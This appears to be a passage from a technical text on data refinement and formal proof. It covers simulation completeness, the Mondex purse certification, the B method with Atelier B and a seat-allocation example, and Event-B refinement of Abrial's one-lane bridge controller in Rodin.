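3. In the same case, every partner of the concrete result is an abstract result from some partner of the starting state: ∀C · (∀A · R ⇒ pre AO) ⇒ (∀A′, C′ · CO ∧ R′ ⇒ (∃A · R ∧ AO)).

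For the coin machine, let R link idle to idle, and ready to both "holding 0" and "holding 1". The only partner of the initial state is idle, which is initial. The coin takes the concrete machine from idle to ready, and the abstract machine can reach either partner of ready from idle. When the button is pressed, the concrete machine displays some bit b and becomes idle. The abstract state "holding b" is a partner of ready and leads to the same display. The coin and the button are also available in the concrete states where the second condition requires them, so all the conditions hold.

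The gluing invariant must also relate every concrete state to at least one abstract state. Woodcock and Davies derive this condition in their general theory from *finalisation*, the final step in which a program reads off its results, but they omit it from their summary of the rules for schemas. Without it, any concrete operations that are always available would satisfy the rules under a gluing invariant that relates no states at all.

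Their own example compares two box offices. The Apollo theatre sets aside a particular ticket when a customer telephones, while the Phoenix cinema only notes the booking and picks a ticket when the customer arrives. A single customer cannot tell the difference, and each system refines the other. Forward simulation proves that the Apollo refines the Phoenix, but proving the converse needs backward simulation. By the same reasoning, a computer can cheat at Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden code. The computer can keep all the codes that fit its answers so far and choose one only when it has to, instead of at the start. The player cannot detect this, so the cheating program is a correct refinement.

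### Why the two methods suffice together

He and colleagues proved that either kind of simulation is enough to establish refinement. They also proved a converse, known as *completeness*. If C refines A, there is always an intermediate data type with a backward simulation linking it to A and a forward simulation linking it to C. This type is a deterministic version of A whose states represent sets of possible abstract states. In the coin machine, its state after the coin would be the set {0, 1}, which leaves the choice open. Because the intermediate type makes no premature choices, a forward simulation can link it to C.

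The theorem assumes that every operation is total, meaning that it has at least one result from every state. Woodcock and Davies make partial operations total by adding an "undefined" state and letting an operation used outside its precondition lead to any state. If the system blocks such a use instead, the usual simulation rules are no longer complete. The backward simulation must also be finitary, meaning that it relates each concrete state to only finitely many abstract states. Hesselink (2014) notes in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* that the 1986 result covers terminating programs. *Prophecy variables*, discussed below with TLA+, are the counterpart of backward simulation for systems that may run forever.

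Completeness guarantees that suitable gluing invariants exist. As with loop invariants, finding them is still up to the developer.

### The Mondex purse

The commercial project Mondex needed the backward rules, which some academics had for years dismissed as having no practical importance. Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues (2008), who wrote and evaluated the proofs, recount the project's history in *The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6*. Mondex stored electronic cash on smartcards and moved it from card to card without a central controller, so anyone who broke the security could in effect have created money. Its developers, then part of the National Westminster Bank, aimed for E6, the highest level of the European security standard ITSEC. E6 required a formal security policy, a formal design and a proof that the design satisfies the policy.

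The team at the software company Logica wrote both models in Z. In the abstract model, each purse has a balance and a record of money lost in failed transfers. A transfer is a single step, specified as an "or" of three schemas: the money arrives, the payer loses it, or nothing happens. If a purse with 10 units pays 3 to a purse with 5, the balances become either 7 and 8, or 7 and 5 with 3 recorded as lost. The security properties are easy to see at this level. The sum of all balances never rises, and the sum of balances and losses never changes.

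The concrete model describes the real protocol. The receiving purse sends a request, the paying purse sends the money, and the receiving purse acknowledges it. A card can lose power at any moment, messages can disappear, and an eavesdropper can record a message and replay it.

The Logica team was confident that the concrete model refined the abstract one but could not prove it with the published rules for Z, which were forward rules. In the abstract model, a transfer succeeds or fails in one step. In the protocol, a payment in transit may still arrive or be lost, so the choice between outcomes occurs at a different point, as with the coin machine. Woodcock, then at Oxford, identified the problem. The team derived backward rules for Z in an 80-page document, because the evaluators would not have accepted rules without a published justification, and then wrote more than 200 pages of proof by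 hand.

The Mondex team also needed an intermediate model. Backward rules work only if the concrete state space excludes impossible states, and for Mondex this requires conditions that relate several purses. Each real purse acts alone, so these conditions do not belong in the concrete design. The team put them in the intermediate model instead. They proved by forward simulation that the concrete model refines the intermediate one, and by backward simulation, which took most of the work, that the intermediate model refines the abstract one.

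During the proof, the team found a small flaw in one of the minor protocols and presented it to the developers as an attack. The developers then changed the design. Mondex became the first product to reach E6. Woodcock and colleagues give both 1997 and 1999 as the date, while Woodcock and King (2004), in *Another tale of two proofs*, give 1999. They also report that nobody found an error in any part of the system where the team had applied formal methods. E6 also required rigorous testing, so this result cannot be credited to the proof alone.

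Unlike in a textbook development, the concrete design of Mondex came first, and the Logica team had to work out an abstract model that fitted it. A very small change to the design would have made this much easier, but the developers refused because the implementation was already too far along. E6 did not require a proof that the code implements the concrete model, and the two differ in places. The model numbers transactions without limit, while the card stores each number in a fixed number of bytes. The team argued informally that the card would wear out before the numbers ran out. The model's log of failed transfers can also grow without limit, but the card has room for only a few entries. The proof also assumes that a cryptographic function never gives two messages the same code, which is only approximately true.

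The evaluators accepted a hand-written proof because the provers of the 1990s could not handle one of this size. In 2006, eight research groups took up a shortened version, published by Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock (2000) as *An Electronic Purse*, to find out whether newer tools could handle it. Schellhorn reports in *ASM Refinement Preserving Invariants* that several of them succeeded. According to *Mondex Verification using KIV*, the KIV group proved the refinement, which was the central claim of the hand proof, twice with its prover KIV, first with the original invariant and then with a more systematic way of finding one. The group later added two more levels of detail, including the cryptography that the original proof had assumed.

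### IBM's CICS

Before Mondex, the best-known industrial use of Z was in CICS, IBM's system for processing business transactions. IBM and Oxford used Z in developing version 3.1 of CICS/ESA, and the work won a Queen's Award for Technological Achievement in 1992. The most widely publicised claims were that customers reported less than half the usual number of errors and that development cost 9% less. *Z/CICS*, a slide from a University of Washington course, gives the saving as almost $5.5 million.

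Finney and Fenton (1996), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of Z*, checked these claims against the public documents. They considered the project important and valuable but concluded that nobody had substantiated the figures. Both figures compare the release with what IBM would otherwise have expected, so their accuracy depends on that estimate.

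## The B method: from abstract machine to generated code

Mondex had a proof for its design but none for the code on the card. The *B method* continues refinement down to a program that a tool can translate into Ada or C. The *B Language Reference Manual* from ClearSy, the French company behind the method's main tool, Atelier B, describes a program as a set of modules. Each module starts as an *abstract machine*, which is its specification. One or more *refinements* may follow, and the last step, the *implementation*, uses only constructs that a computer can execute.

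### The abstract machine

This machine hands out seats numbered 1 to 4:

```
MACHINE Seats
ABSTRACT_VARIABLES free
INVARIANT free ⊆ 1..4
INITIALISATION free := 1..4
OPERATIONS
  s ← take =
    PRE free ≠ ∅ THEN
      ANY x WHERE x ∈ free THEN
        s := x || free := free − {x}
      END
    END
END
```

The variable *free* is the set of free seats. The operation *take* returns a seat s and removes it from the set. ANY picks some x that satisfies the condition after WHERE but leaves open which one. || performs two assignments at once. Other modules can change *free* only by calling the machine's operations.

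Cansell and Méry explain in *Foundations of the B Method* that a developer using B writes each operation and its precondition in full, then has to prove that the operation preserves the invariant. In Z, by contrast, the invariant is part of every operation and affects that operation's meaning.

### Programs as substitutions

B writes [S]R for the weakest precondition wp(S, R). For an assignment this is a substitution, so B calls all its statements *generalised substitutions*. Each has a rule that turns a postcondition into a precondition:

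| Statement S | [S]R |
|---|---|
| x := E | R with E in place of x |
| PRE P THEN T END | P ∧ [T]R |
| SELECT G THEN T END | G ⇒ [T]R |
| ANY x WHERE P THEN T END | ∀x · (P ⇒ [T]R) |
| CHOICE T OR U END | [T]R ∧ [U]R |
| T ; U | [T][U]R |

PRE and SELECT differ when their condition is false. For PRE, [S]R is then false, so the statement guarantees nothing. For SELECT, [S]R is true for every R, so the statement can never run and is a miracle in Morgan's sense. B operations have preconditions, while Event-B events have guards.

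### Preserving the invariant

Let I be the invariant, P the precondition of an operation and S its body. The first central obligation is

I ∧ P ⇒ [S]I.

In words: if the invariant and the precondition hold before the operation, then the invariant holds afterwards, whichever result the operation produces.

If *free* = {2, 4}, then I and P hold because the set is a non-empty subset of 1..4. By the rule for ANY, [S]I means that {2, 4} − {x} is a subset of 1..4 for every x in {2, 4}. The two possible results, {4} and {2}, are both subsets of 1..4. In general, I and P imply [S]I because removing an element from a subset of 1..4 leaves a subset of 1..4. A similar obligation requires the initialisation to establish the invariant, which it does because 1..4 is a subset of itself.

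### The refinement

The refinement replaces the set with four booleans and always chooses the lowest free seat:

```
REFINEMENT Seats_r
REFINES Seats
CONCRETE_VARIABLES vacant
INVARIANT
  vacant ∈ 1..4 → BOOL ∧
  free = {j | j ∈ 1..4 ∧ vacant(j) = TRUE}
INITIALISATION vacant := (1..4) × {TRUE}
OPERATIONS
  s ← take =
    ANY x WHERE
      x ∈ 1..4 ∧ vacant(x) = TRUE ∧
      ∀j·(j ∈ 1..x−1 ⇒ vacant(j) = FALSE)
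    THEN
      s := x || vacant(x) := FALSE
    END
END
```

The invariant of a refinement includes the gluing invariant J, which here says that *free* contains exactly the seats marked TRUE. With S as the abstract body and T as the concrete one, the second central obligation is

I ∧ J ∧ P ⇒ [T]¬[S]¬J.

The innermost part, [S]¬J, means that every abstract result fails to match the concrete state. Its negation, ¬[S]¬J, means that at least one abstract result matches. Putting [T] in front requires this after every result of T. The whole formula therefore means that if the two states match and the precondition holds, every concrete result has an abstract counterpart. This is forward simulation, written with weakest preconditions.

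For *free* = {2, 4}, *vacant* is FALSE, TRUE, FALSE, TRUE. The concrete operation can only return seat 2 and leave FALSE, FALSE, FALSE, TRUE. The abstract operation can either return 2 and leave {4}, which matches the concrete result, or return 4 and leave {2}, which does not. One match is enough, so the obligation holds. Without the two negations, the formula [T][S]J would require both abstract results to match, and this refinement would fail for making a choice that the specification left open. If T returned seat 1 instead of seat 2, no abstract result would match and the proof would fail.

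The outputs have to match as well as the states, so for an operation with an output, the full obligation gives the two outputs different names and adds their equality to J. Without this equality, T could mark seat 2 as taken and return 4.

Cansell and Méry use the same double negation to describe the possible results of a single statement. The formula ¬[S](x ≠ x′) means that S is not guaranteed to end with x different from x′, so x′ is a possible result.

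### The implementation in B0

*B0* is the part of the B language that a translator can turn into ordinary code. Course slides by Franceschino (2017), in *B Method*, list which statements each kind of component may contain:

| Statement | Machine | Refinement | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, IF | yes | yes | yes |
| PRE, ANY, CHOICE, two assignments at once | yes | yes | no |
| Sequence, local variables | no | yes | yes |
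| WHILE loop | no | no | yes |

The implementation of *take* keeps the array *vacant* and replaces the ANY statement with a search:

```
s ← take =
  VAR i, v IN
    i := 1; v := vacant(1);
    WHILE v = FALSE DO
      i := i + 1; v := vacant(i)
    INVARIANT
      i ∈ 1..4 ∧ v = vacant(i) ∧
      TRUE ∉ vacant[1..i−1] ∧ TRUE ∈ vacant[i..4]
    VARIANT 4 − i
    END;
    s := i; vacant(i) := FALSE
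  END
```

The variable v is needed because conditions in B0 can compare names and constants but not array elements. The second line of the loop invariant means that no seat before i is free and that some seat from i onwards is free.

The refinement obligation applies again, now with Seats_r as the abstract version. Because the code contains a loop, B's rule for WHILE splits the proof into five parts. With seats 2 and 4 free, they are:

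1. The loop invariant holds at the start. Here i is 1 and v is FALSE. There are no seats before seat 1, and seat 2 is free. In general, the precondition guarantees that some seat is free.
2. Each turn preserves it. The loop continues only if v is FALSE, so seat i is taken and a free seat must come later. Therefore i is at most 3, and i + 1 is still a valid seat number.
3. The variant 4 − i is never negative, because i is at most 4.
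4. The variant falls with each turn, here from 3 to 2.
5. When the loop stops, v is TRUE and every earlier seat is taken. So i is the lowest free seat, here 2, as Seats_r requires.

B0 also requires proof that every array index lies within the array and that every integer lies within the range the target computer can store. The second part of the loop proof already shows that *vacant*(i) never goes past seat 4.

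The translator then drops the invariant and the variant, which serve only the proof. In Ada the loop could read:

```
while v = False loop
   i := i + 1;
   v := vacant(i);
end loop;
```

### Dividing a large development

An implementation can *import* other abstract machines and call their operations. Its developer relies only on their specifications, so changing the array inside Seats does not affect any proof about a booking office that imports Seats. The developer must prove the precondition *free* ≠ ∅ at every call of *take*. The booking office's code cannot test this directly, since it may refer to an imported machine's abstract variables only in invariants, variants and assertions, so in practice Seats would need a second operation that reports whether a seat is free.

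ClearSy's manual allows a project to import each copy of a machine only once, so every variable has one owner, though other modules can get read access. The imports form a tree, with the main module at the root. The manual also forbids simultaneous calls to two operations that modify the same included machine. Suppose an invariant requires that two doors are never both open, and each door's operation opens it only if the other is closed. Either operation is safe alone, but if both run at once when both doors are closed, both doors open.

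Some modules, called *base machines*, are specified in B but implemented in hand-written code, typically for input, output and other system functions. Proofs about the modules that call them assume that this code meets its specification.

In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, ClearSy engineers Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report that a large train-control project has 233 machines, 46 intermediate refinements and 213 implementations, about 100,000 lines of B in total. Another 110,000 lines, for functions not critical to safety, are written by hand. Most modules evidently go from machine to implementation in a single step. Lecomte and colleagues add that the specification should be clearly different from the algorithm, because otherwise the proof only compares a text with a copy of itself.

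### What Atelier B proves

Atelier B checks types and names, generates the obligations, and tries to prove them automatically. The train-control project produced 23,000 obligations. The prover proved 83% of them automatically, which left roughly 3,900 for people to prove interactively.

In Lecomte's slides *The Atelier B Proof System and Its Improvements* (2018), a tutorial machine for managing resources has 30 proof obligations. The prover proves 24 of them at its weakest setting and 28 at its strongest, and a few interactive commands deal with the other two. Obligations from real projects are harder, mainly because they have so many hypotheses. One from the Beijing metro had about 1,400, although its goal was only to show that a value fits into a 32-bit integer.

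Lecomte estimates that an engineer proves about 16 obligations a day, at around €35 each. Partly because of this cost, the core of the prover had not changed since 1998. A new version could break the saved proofs of train software already in service, and customers do not want to pay to have the software proved again.

ClearSy has therefore made its improvements around the core. Its *Atelier B Professional Edition 24.04 Release Notes* (2024) describe connections to four outside provers, including Z3 and CVC5. The free edition can also translate B0 into Rust, according to *Exciting News* (2024). As of the version described in *Release Notes Atelier B Professional Edition 25.02* (2025), the editor can display a counterexample when an outside prover finds an obligation false and is able to produce one. This helps developers tell a mistake in the model from a true formula that is hard to prove.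 The same version added counter-verification of proofs and an archive format for a forthcoming product, Atelier B Certifier. The May update, described in *Release Notes Atelier B Professional Edition 25.05* (2025), fixed several bugs and added three small features, including an option to sort saved proofs by estimated cost so that they replay faster.

*The B WORKBOOK* (2025) adds to the training material with seven exercises that lead from a specification to a compiled program. According to its announcement, an extended version was planned for 2026.

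### When users add proof rules

No prover can prove every true formula of B, so Atelier B lets users add their own rules. A rule replaces one pattern with another, and single letters in it match any expression. Franceschino illustrates the danger with the rule P == btrue, which turns every formula into "true". With this rule in the rule file, the prover accepts every proof obligation, including false ones. He describes the prover as having no safe core. Isabelle, by contrast, checks every inference with a small fixed kernel.

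The train-control project added 3,000 rules. A second Atelier B prover, which uses a different method, proved 85% of them. A person had to write an argument for each of the remaining 450 or so. Lecomte and colleagues say that a third party then has to validate such arguments.

Lecomte reports a case in which this kind of review failed. A model of train software contained a constant C that described clock ticks over unlimited time, and the properties listed for C mistakenly included both C(m+124) = TRUE and C(m+124) = FALSE. These imply TRUE = FALSE, from which a prover can derive anything, so the whole project became provable.

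B normally catches such contradictions, because the implementation must give each constant a value and the developer must prove that the value has the stated properties. The team could not do this for an infinite function, so it added a rule that accepted the proof obligation, backed by a proof on paper. Lecomte wrote that proof and two other experts checked it, but an independent assessor found the contradiction. This case shows that expert review of a paper proof can miss a plain contradiction, though not how often that happens.

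### Automatic refinement

An automatic refinement tool can also write part of the concrete model. It applies transformation rules to the specification, gradually replacing abstract variables and statements with concrete ones. For the seats, one rule could turn a subset of 1..4 into an array of booleans, and another could turn "any x in this set" into a search loop with its invariant and variant. The result is ordinary B, so Atelier B can generate the usual obligations for it. If a transformation rule is wrong, it should produce an unprovable obligation.

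Lecomte and colleagues describe such a tool in LCHIP, a ClearSy platform for small safety-critical controllers. To keep both refinement and proof automatic, LCHIP accepts only programs that run in a fixed cycle, use booleans, integers and arrays of these, and contain only algorithms of bounded complexity. The programs cannot have parallel processes, and no interrupt may change their variables. Lecomte and colleagues still presented the fully automatic route from model to running hardware as a goal that depended on further research.

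### What a B proof leaves to trust

Even if Atelier B reports every obligation for the seats as proved, the running program depends on several things outside the proof:

- The obligation generator and the prover must be sound, along with every rule that users have added. Independent experts have audited the prover's built-in rules.
- The translator must preserve the meaning of B0. If it numbered the array from 0 in one place and from 1 in another, the program would mark the wrong seat.
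- The compiler must translate the Ada or C correctly.
- The processor and memory must work. A memory fault could turn a taken seat into a free one.
- Hand-written code must meet its specification and respect preconditions. If it calls *take* when no seat is free, the loop goes on to read *vacant*(5), which does not exist.

LCHIP reduces the risk from the translator, the compiler and the hardware by duplicating both the tool chain and the microcontroller. One tool chain translates the B model into C and compiles it with a standard compiler, while the other uses ClearSy's own compiler. Two microcontrollers each run both versions and compare the results, and a controller restarts if the results differ.

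All four copies come from the same B model, however, so they would agree even if the specification were wrong. For example, Lecomte's slides specify sorting by requiring only that ten numbers end up in descending order, presumably as a simplification for teaching. A program that overwrites all ten with zeros would meet this specification, and Atelier B could prove that program correct.

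## Event-B: refining a model of a whole system

A B specification describes software, but the people who order the software usually care about something outside it, such as keeping two cars from meeting head-on on a one-lane bridge. This also depends on the sensors, traffic lights and drivers, so Event-B puts them in one model with the controller. *Rodin* (Abrial, Butler and colleagues, 2009) lists a mechanical press, a train network and a concurrent routing algorithm among the systems modelled this way. Engineers have also used Event-B for train control, spacecraft and aircraft landing gear.

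Such a model is *closed*, meaning it contains both the controller and everything the controller reacts to. In B, other code calls an operation and has to respect its precondition. An event in Event-B, such as a car driving onto the bridge, has no caller and may happen whenever its guard is true.

### Contexts, machines and events

A *context* contains the fixed parts of a model, namely its constants, its basic sets and the axioms about them. A *machine* contains the variables, their invariant and the events that change them.

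An *event* has a guard and an action that changes one or more variables simultaneously. Besides ordinary assignments, an action can use x :∈ S, which gives x any element of the set S, and x :| P, which gives x any new value that satisfies the condition P. An event can also have parameters, such as the identity of the person entering a building. Only one event occurs at a time, and if several guards are true, any of those events may occur next. An event without a guard sets the initial values.

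Event-B took its mathematical language, typed set theory, from B. It took the idea of a state with a collection of guarded actions from *action systems*, a formalism in Back's work on parallel and reactive programs. This structure suits concurrent systems because the events of many components can interleave in any order.

### The proof obligations

Let v be the variables of an abstract machine and w those of a machine that refines it. I is the abstract invariant and J the gluing invariant. The abstract event has guard G and effect E, where E relates the values before the event to the values after it. The concrete event has guard H and effect F. As in Z, a prime marks values after the event, and V is a variant. For events without parameters, the obligations in Hoang, in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, come down to these:

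| Obligation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant preservation (INV) | I ∧ G ∧ E ⇒ I′ | The invariant still holds after the event. |
| Feasibility (FIS) | I ∧ G ⇒ ∃v′ · E | When the guard is true, the action has a possible result. |
| Guard strengthening (GRD) | I ∧ J ∧ H ⇒ G | The concrete event can occur only where the abstract one can. |
| Simulation (SIM) | I ∧ J ∧ H ∧ F ∧ W ⇒ E | The abstract event allows the matching result. |
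| Invariant preservation in a refinement (INV) | I ∧ J ∧ H ∧ F ∧ W ⇒ J′ | The two states still match afterwards. |
| Variant is a number (NAT) | I ∧ J ∧ H ⇒ V ∈ ℕ | The variant is a whole number, never negative. |
| Variant falls (VAR) | I ∧ J ∧ H ∧ F ⇒ V′ < V | Each new event lowers the variant. |

W is a *witness*, a condition supplied by the developer that states which abstract result matches the concrete one. Without it, GRD, SIM and the refinement version of INV would form a single obligation:

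I ∧ J ∧ H ∧ F ⇒ ∃v′ · (G ∧ E ∧ J′).

This is the result condition of forward simulation. Naming the matching result removes the "there exists", so a tool can split the formula into smaller ones. The developer must also show that a value satisfying the witness exists, which is trivial if the witness has the form v′ = some expression.

A refinement often adds events for changes that were invisible in the abstract machine. Such a *new event* must refine *skip*, the event that does nothing. The guard of skip is always true, so guard strengthening is trivial. Its effect is v′ = v, so the remaining proof must show that the new event keeps J true while the abstract variables stay the same.

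NAT and VAR apply to new events that the developer declares *convergent*, meaning that they cannot run forever without some other event occurring. If convergence can be proved only in a later refinement, the developer can mark the event as *anticipated* and, until then, prove only that it never raises the variant.

### Cars on a bridge

In *Controlling Cars on a Bridge*, Abrial (2011) develops a controller for a narrow bridge between the mainland and a small island. Only a limited number of cars may be on the bridge and the island together, and the bridge carries traffic in one direction at a time. The equipment consists of two traffic lights and four car sensors. Abrial introduces the limit first, then the one-way rule, then the lights and finally the sensors.

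The first model doesn't even distinguish the bridge from the island. The constant d is the maximum number of cars. The variable n is the current number, which starts at 0, and the invariant is that n is a whole number from 0 to d. The model has two events:

| Event | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| ML_out | n < d | n rises by 1 |
| ML_in | 0 < n | n falls by 1 |

A car leaves the mainland in ML_out and returns in ML_in. Abrial first writes both events without guards. For ML_out, preserving the invariant then requires that n ≤ d imply n + 1 ≤ d, which is false when n = d, so he adds the missing assumption, n < d, as the guard. The failed proof for ML_in leads to the guard 0 < n in the same way.

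Abrial also wants the system to run forever, so at least one guard must always be true: n < d ∨ 0 < n. The proof fails if d = 0, because then no car can ever enter. The context therefore includes the axiom d > 0.

### The one-way bridge

The first refinement replaces n with three variables. The number of cars on the bridge heading for the island is a, the number on the island is b, and the number on the bridge heading for the mainland is c. The gluing invariant is

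a + b + c = n,

and the one-way rule is the further invariant a = 0 ∨ c = 0. There are two new events, IL_in for a car reaching the island and IL_out for a car leaving it:

| Event | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| ML_out | a + b < d and c = 0 | a rises by 1 |
| IL_in | 0 < a | a falls by 1 and b rises by 1 |
| IL_out | 0 < b and a = 0 | b falls by 1 and c rises by 1 |
| ML_in | 0 < c | c falls by 1 |

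For ML_out, guard strengthening requires that a + b < d and c = 0 together imply the old guard, n < d. Since c = 0, the gluing invariant becomes a + b = n, so a + b < d gives n < d. The new guard is strictly stronger. If d = 2 and the only car is on its way back, n = 1, so the old guard lets another car leave the mainland, but the new one does not.

The other obligations for ML_out also have short proofs. Simulation follows immediately from the witness n′ = n + 1. The event preserves the gluing invariant because (a + 1) + b + c = n + 1, and it preserves the one-way rule because c is still 0.

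IL_in and IL_out must refine skip, so they may not change n. Each moves one car from one group to another, which leaves the sum a + b + c unchanged. IL_out preserves the one-way rule because its guard requires a = 0. IL_in preserves it because the guard 0 < a and the rule together imply that c = 0, and the event does not change c.

Finally, the new events must not run forever by themselves. Abrial's variant is 2a + b:

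- IL_in changes it to 2(a − 1) + (b + 1) = 2a + b − 1.
- IL_out changes it to 2a + (b − 1) = 2a + b − 1.

The factor 2 is there because a car heading for the island still has two new events ahead of it, while a car on the island has one. The simpler sum a + b would fail, since IL_in does not change it. For d = 2, a run could look like this:

| Event | a | b | c | n | 2a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
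| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ML_out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ML_out | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| IL_in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| IL_in | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| IL_out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ML_in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ML_out raises the variant, which is allowed because it is an old event. Newer versions of Rodin, Event-B's main tool, also support *lexicographic* variants, according to the Event-B wiki's *Rodin Platform 3.5 Release Notes*. The pair (a, b) decreases if a decreases, or if a is unchanged and b decreases. With this pair as the variant, the developer would not need to find the factor 2.

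### Traffic lights and a head-on collision

Drivers cannot see a, b and c, so the second refinement adds two traffic lights. The guard of ML_out is now simply that the mainland light is green, and the guard of IL_out that the island light is green. Two invariants connect the lights to the counts:

- If the mainland light is green, then a + b < d and c = 0.
- If the island light is green, then 0 < b and a = 0.

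Two new events turn the lights green when these conditions hold. Abrial then tries to prove that ML_out preserves the second invariant, which requires a = 0 when the island light is green. In that case the event changes a from 0 to 1, so the proof gets stuck on the goal 1 = 0. The remaining hypotheses are that both lights are green.

This can happen in the model. Suppose d = 2 and one car has crossed to the island. The mainland light may still be green, since there is room for another car and no car is on the way back. The island light may also turn green, since a car is waiting and no car is on the way over. A car can then enter the bridge from each end.

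The missing invariant is that at least one light is red. To preserve it, each event that turns a light green must also turn the other one red. Nobody had written this rule down, but Abrial points out that it follows from two of the written requirements, that the bridge is one-way and that cars pass only on green.

Other proofs also fail because ML_out leaves the mainland light green even when the car fills the last free place, and IL_out leaves the island light green even when the last car departs. Abrial splits each event in two, one of which turns the light red. The proof of convergence then fails because the lights can change back and forth forever without any car moving. Abrial fixes this by letting a light turn green only after a car has passed in the other direction since that direction's light last turned green. Two variables, each 0 or 1, record this, and their sum is the variant.

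Abrial counts three errors that the proofs revealed in the first model and four in this one. This is a lecture example, so the counts illustrate how the method works but are not an estimate of how many errors it would find in practice.

### Sensors and real cars

The third refinement separates the controller's counts from the actual numbers of cars, which the earlier models treated as the same. The actual numbers are A, B and C, and the controller's counts are a, b and c. When a car drives off a sensor, the sensor switches from on to off and sends a message. The controller updates its count when it handles the message.

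In between, the counts can differ. If a car has just left the mainland and no other message is waiting, then A = a + 1. Twelve invariants cover the possible combinations of waiting messages. Abrial uses them to prove that the physical cars meet the original requirements, A + B + C ≤ d and A = 0 ∨ C = 0.

The finished model has eight physical events, such as a car arriving at a sensor, and eight controller events. It also makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit. In the model, a car passes a light only when it is green, so the proof does not cover a driver who runs a red light. The model also assumes that no car arrives at a sensor until the controller has handled that sensor's previous message. Abrial turns this second assumption into a new requirement that the controller be fast enough, but the requirement cannot be proved in the model because the model has no clock.

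### Modelling and proving in Rodin

The bridge development has 252 proof obligations: 6 for the first model, then 27, 81 and 138 for the three refinements. Rodin, an open-source environment for Event-B, proved all but four of them automatically.

After each change, Rodin checks the model in the background, regenerates the obligations and tries to prove them, much as a modern programming environment compiles code during editing. Abrial and colleagues reject the usual view that development starts from a finished specification, because they want developers to notice mistakes at once, including those made while writing the specification.

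A system that records who is inside a building illustrates the cycle. An invariant requires that nobody be in both of the sets *in* and *out*. The first version of the event Enter adds a person to *in* but does not remove that person from *out*, so one proof obligation stays open and links to the faulty event. A later refinement replaces the two sets with a status for each person, and guard strengthening fails because nothing connects the status OUT to the set *out*. The failed obligation itself then becomes a gluing invariant, which states that everyone with status OUT is in *out*.

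Frequent changes are practical only if old proofs can be reused. Rodin records which hypotheses each proof used and keeps the proof as long as those hypotheses and the goal stay the same. It also gives each obligation a fixed name made up of its event, invariant and type, so that it can find the old proof quickly. Abrial and colleagues report from their own experience, without measurements, that working this way leads to models with fewer errors and easier proofs.

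The share of automatic proofs depends heavily on the model. Carro, in *Sequential programs, refinement, and proof obligations*, uses Rodin to develop binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly narrowing the range. He lists six obligations for one refinement. The provers discharged one automatically, and the other five needed human intervention. The proofs for binary search need facts about all pairs of positions in an array, while those for the bridge need only simple arithmetic. Carro notes that the results also vary with the provers' versions and the computer's speed.

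Rodin can call on outside provers for harder goals. Slides on the Event-B wiki (2025) list the Atelier B provers, Z3, CVC4 and CVC5. Rodin often performs several proof steps at once, which makes its proofs hard for students to follow. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (2026) describes an interactive prover that applies Event-B's more than 600 rules one at a time and can export the finished proof to Rodin.

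That prover belongs to ProB, an animator and model checker for B and Event-B. A *model checker* explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that violates the invariant. ProB can run the bridge model with d = 2 and display a sequence of events that ends with both lights green, which is easier to understand than the goal 1 = 0. But it can cover every reachable state only when the sets and number ranges are finite and small. A complete check for d = 2 does not show that the invariant holds for d = 200, whereas the proof covers every d.

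If an obligation fails but ProB finds no violation, the invariant may be too weak. In that case, the developer should strengthen it instead of changing the events.

### Decomposition, code and continuous change

By the third refinement, every event has to preserve dozens of invariants. *Decomposition* splits a model into parts that different teams can refine separately. In 2009 Abrial and colleagues planned two styles of decomposition for Rodin. The parts could share variables, or they could share events, which would then occur in both parts at once. For the bridge, the controller and the surroundings could share the variables for the lights and the sensor messages. Neither team could then freely change how these variables are represented, so the plan included an extra obligation for shared variables.

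Only the controller's part of the bridge model should become code, since the car events describe the world, not the software. In 2009, code generation was still only planned, and one proposal was to translate Event-B into B and use B's existing code generators. Two years later, Abrial's lecture listed translators into software and hardware languages among the tools available in Rodin.

Events change a system's state in sudden jumps, but the speed of a car or the temperature of a tank changes continuously. Systems that combine both kinds of change are called *hybrid*. One way to model them in set theory is to represent a car's position as a function of time and have events determine how the function continues. Abrial, Wen Su and Huibiao Zhu published a formalisation of hybrid systems in Event-B in 2012, and Guillaume Dupont and colleagues later worked on refining continuous behaviour by proof.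 *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) builds on this work and treats restructuring a hybrid model as a refinement to prove.

### What the standard obligations leave out

In Z, the concrete operation must be available wherever the abstract one is. Guard strengthening in Event-B instead allows a concrete event to occur less often than the abstract one. If a developer changed every guard in the bridge model to "false", GRD, SIM and INV would all hold and the bridge would be safe, but no car could ever move.

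To exclude this, the developer has to add *relative deadlock freedom*, which requires that some concrete event can occur whenever some abstract event can. Abrial proves it for the one-way bridge by cases. If c > 0, a car can return to the mainland, and if a > 0, a car can reach the island. Otherwise the bridge is empty. If there are cars on the island, one can leave it, and if there are none, a car can leave the mainland, because d > 0. Abrial calls this obligation optional, because some systems are meant to stop. Hoang and Carro explain how to state such conditions as theorems in Rodin.

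A system that never deadlocks can still leave someone waiting forever. A *liveness* property requires that something eventually happen, and Abrial's finished controller lacks one that drivers would probably expect. In the last row of the table above, one car is still on the island and another has just returned to the mainland, so the mainland light may turn green and the island light red. The island light can turn green again only after a car leaves the mainland, so if no car comes, the driver on the island waits forever. The model is not deadlocked, since a car could leave the mainland at any time. Ruling this out requires either assuming that cars keep arriving or changing the rule for the lights, and in both cases proving a property that the standard obligations do not include.

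The obligations also do not determine the order in which to introduce the requirements. Abrial plans the order in advance but expects to revise it during the development. Because he started with the limit on cars, he could prove it in a model with one variable. If he had started with the sensors, he would have needed the invariants about waiting messages before he could prove anything about the physical cars. *Event-B Agent* (2026), a system that uses language models to write Event-B models, plans the order in its first stage.

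The plan also has to allow for steps that add no requirements. In Hoang's example, a course management system, the last refinement only replaces two variables with one, but it accounts for about half of all the proof obligations.

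## Refinement mappings in TLA+

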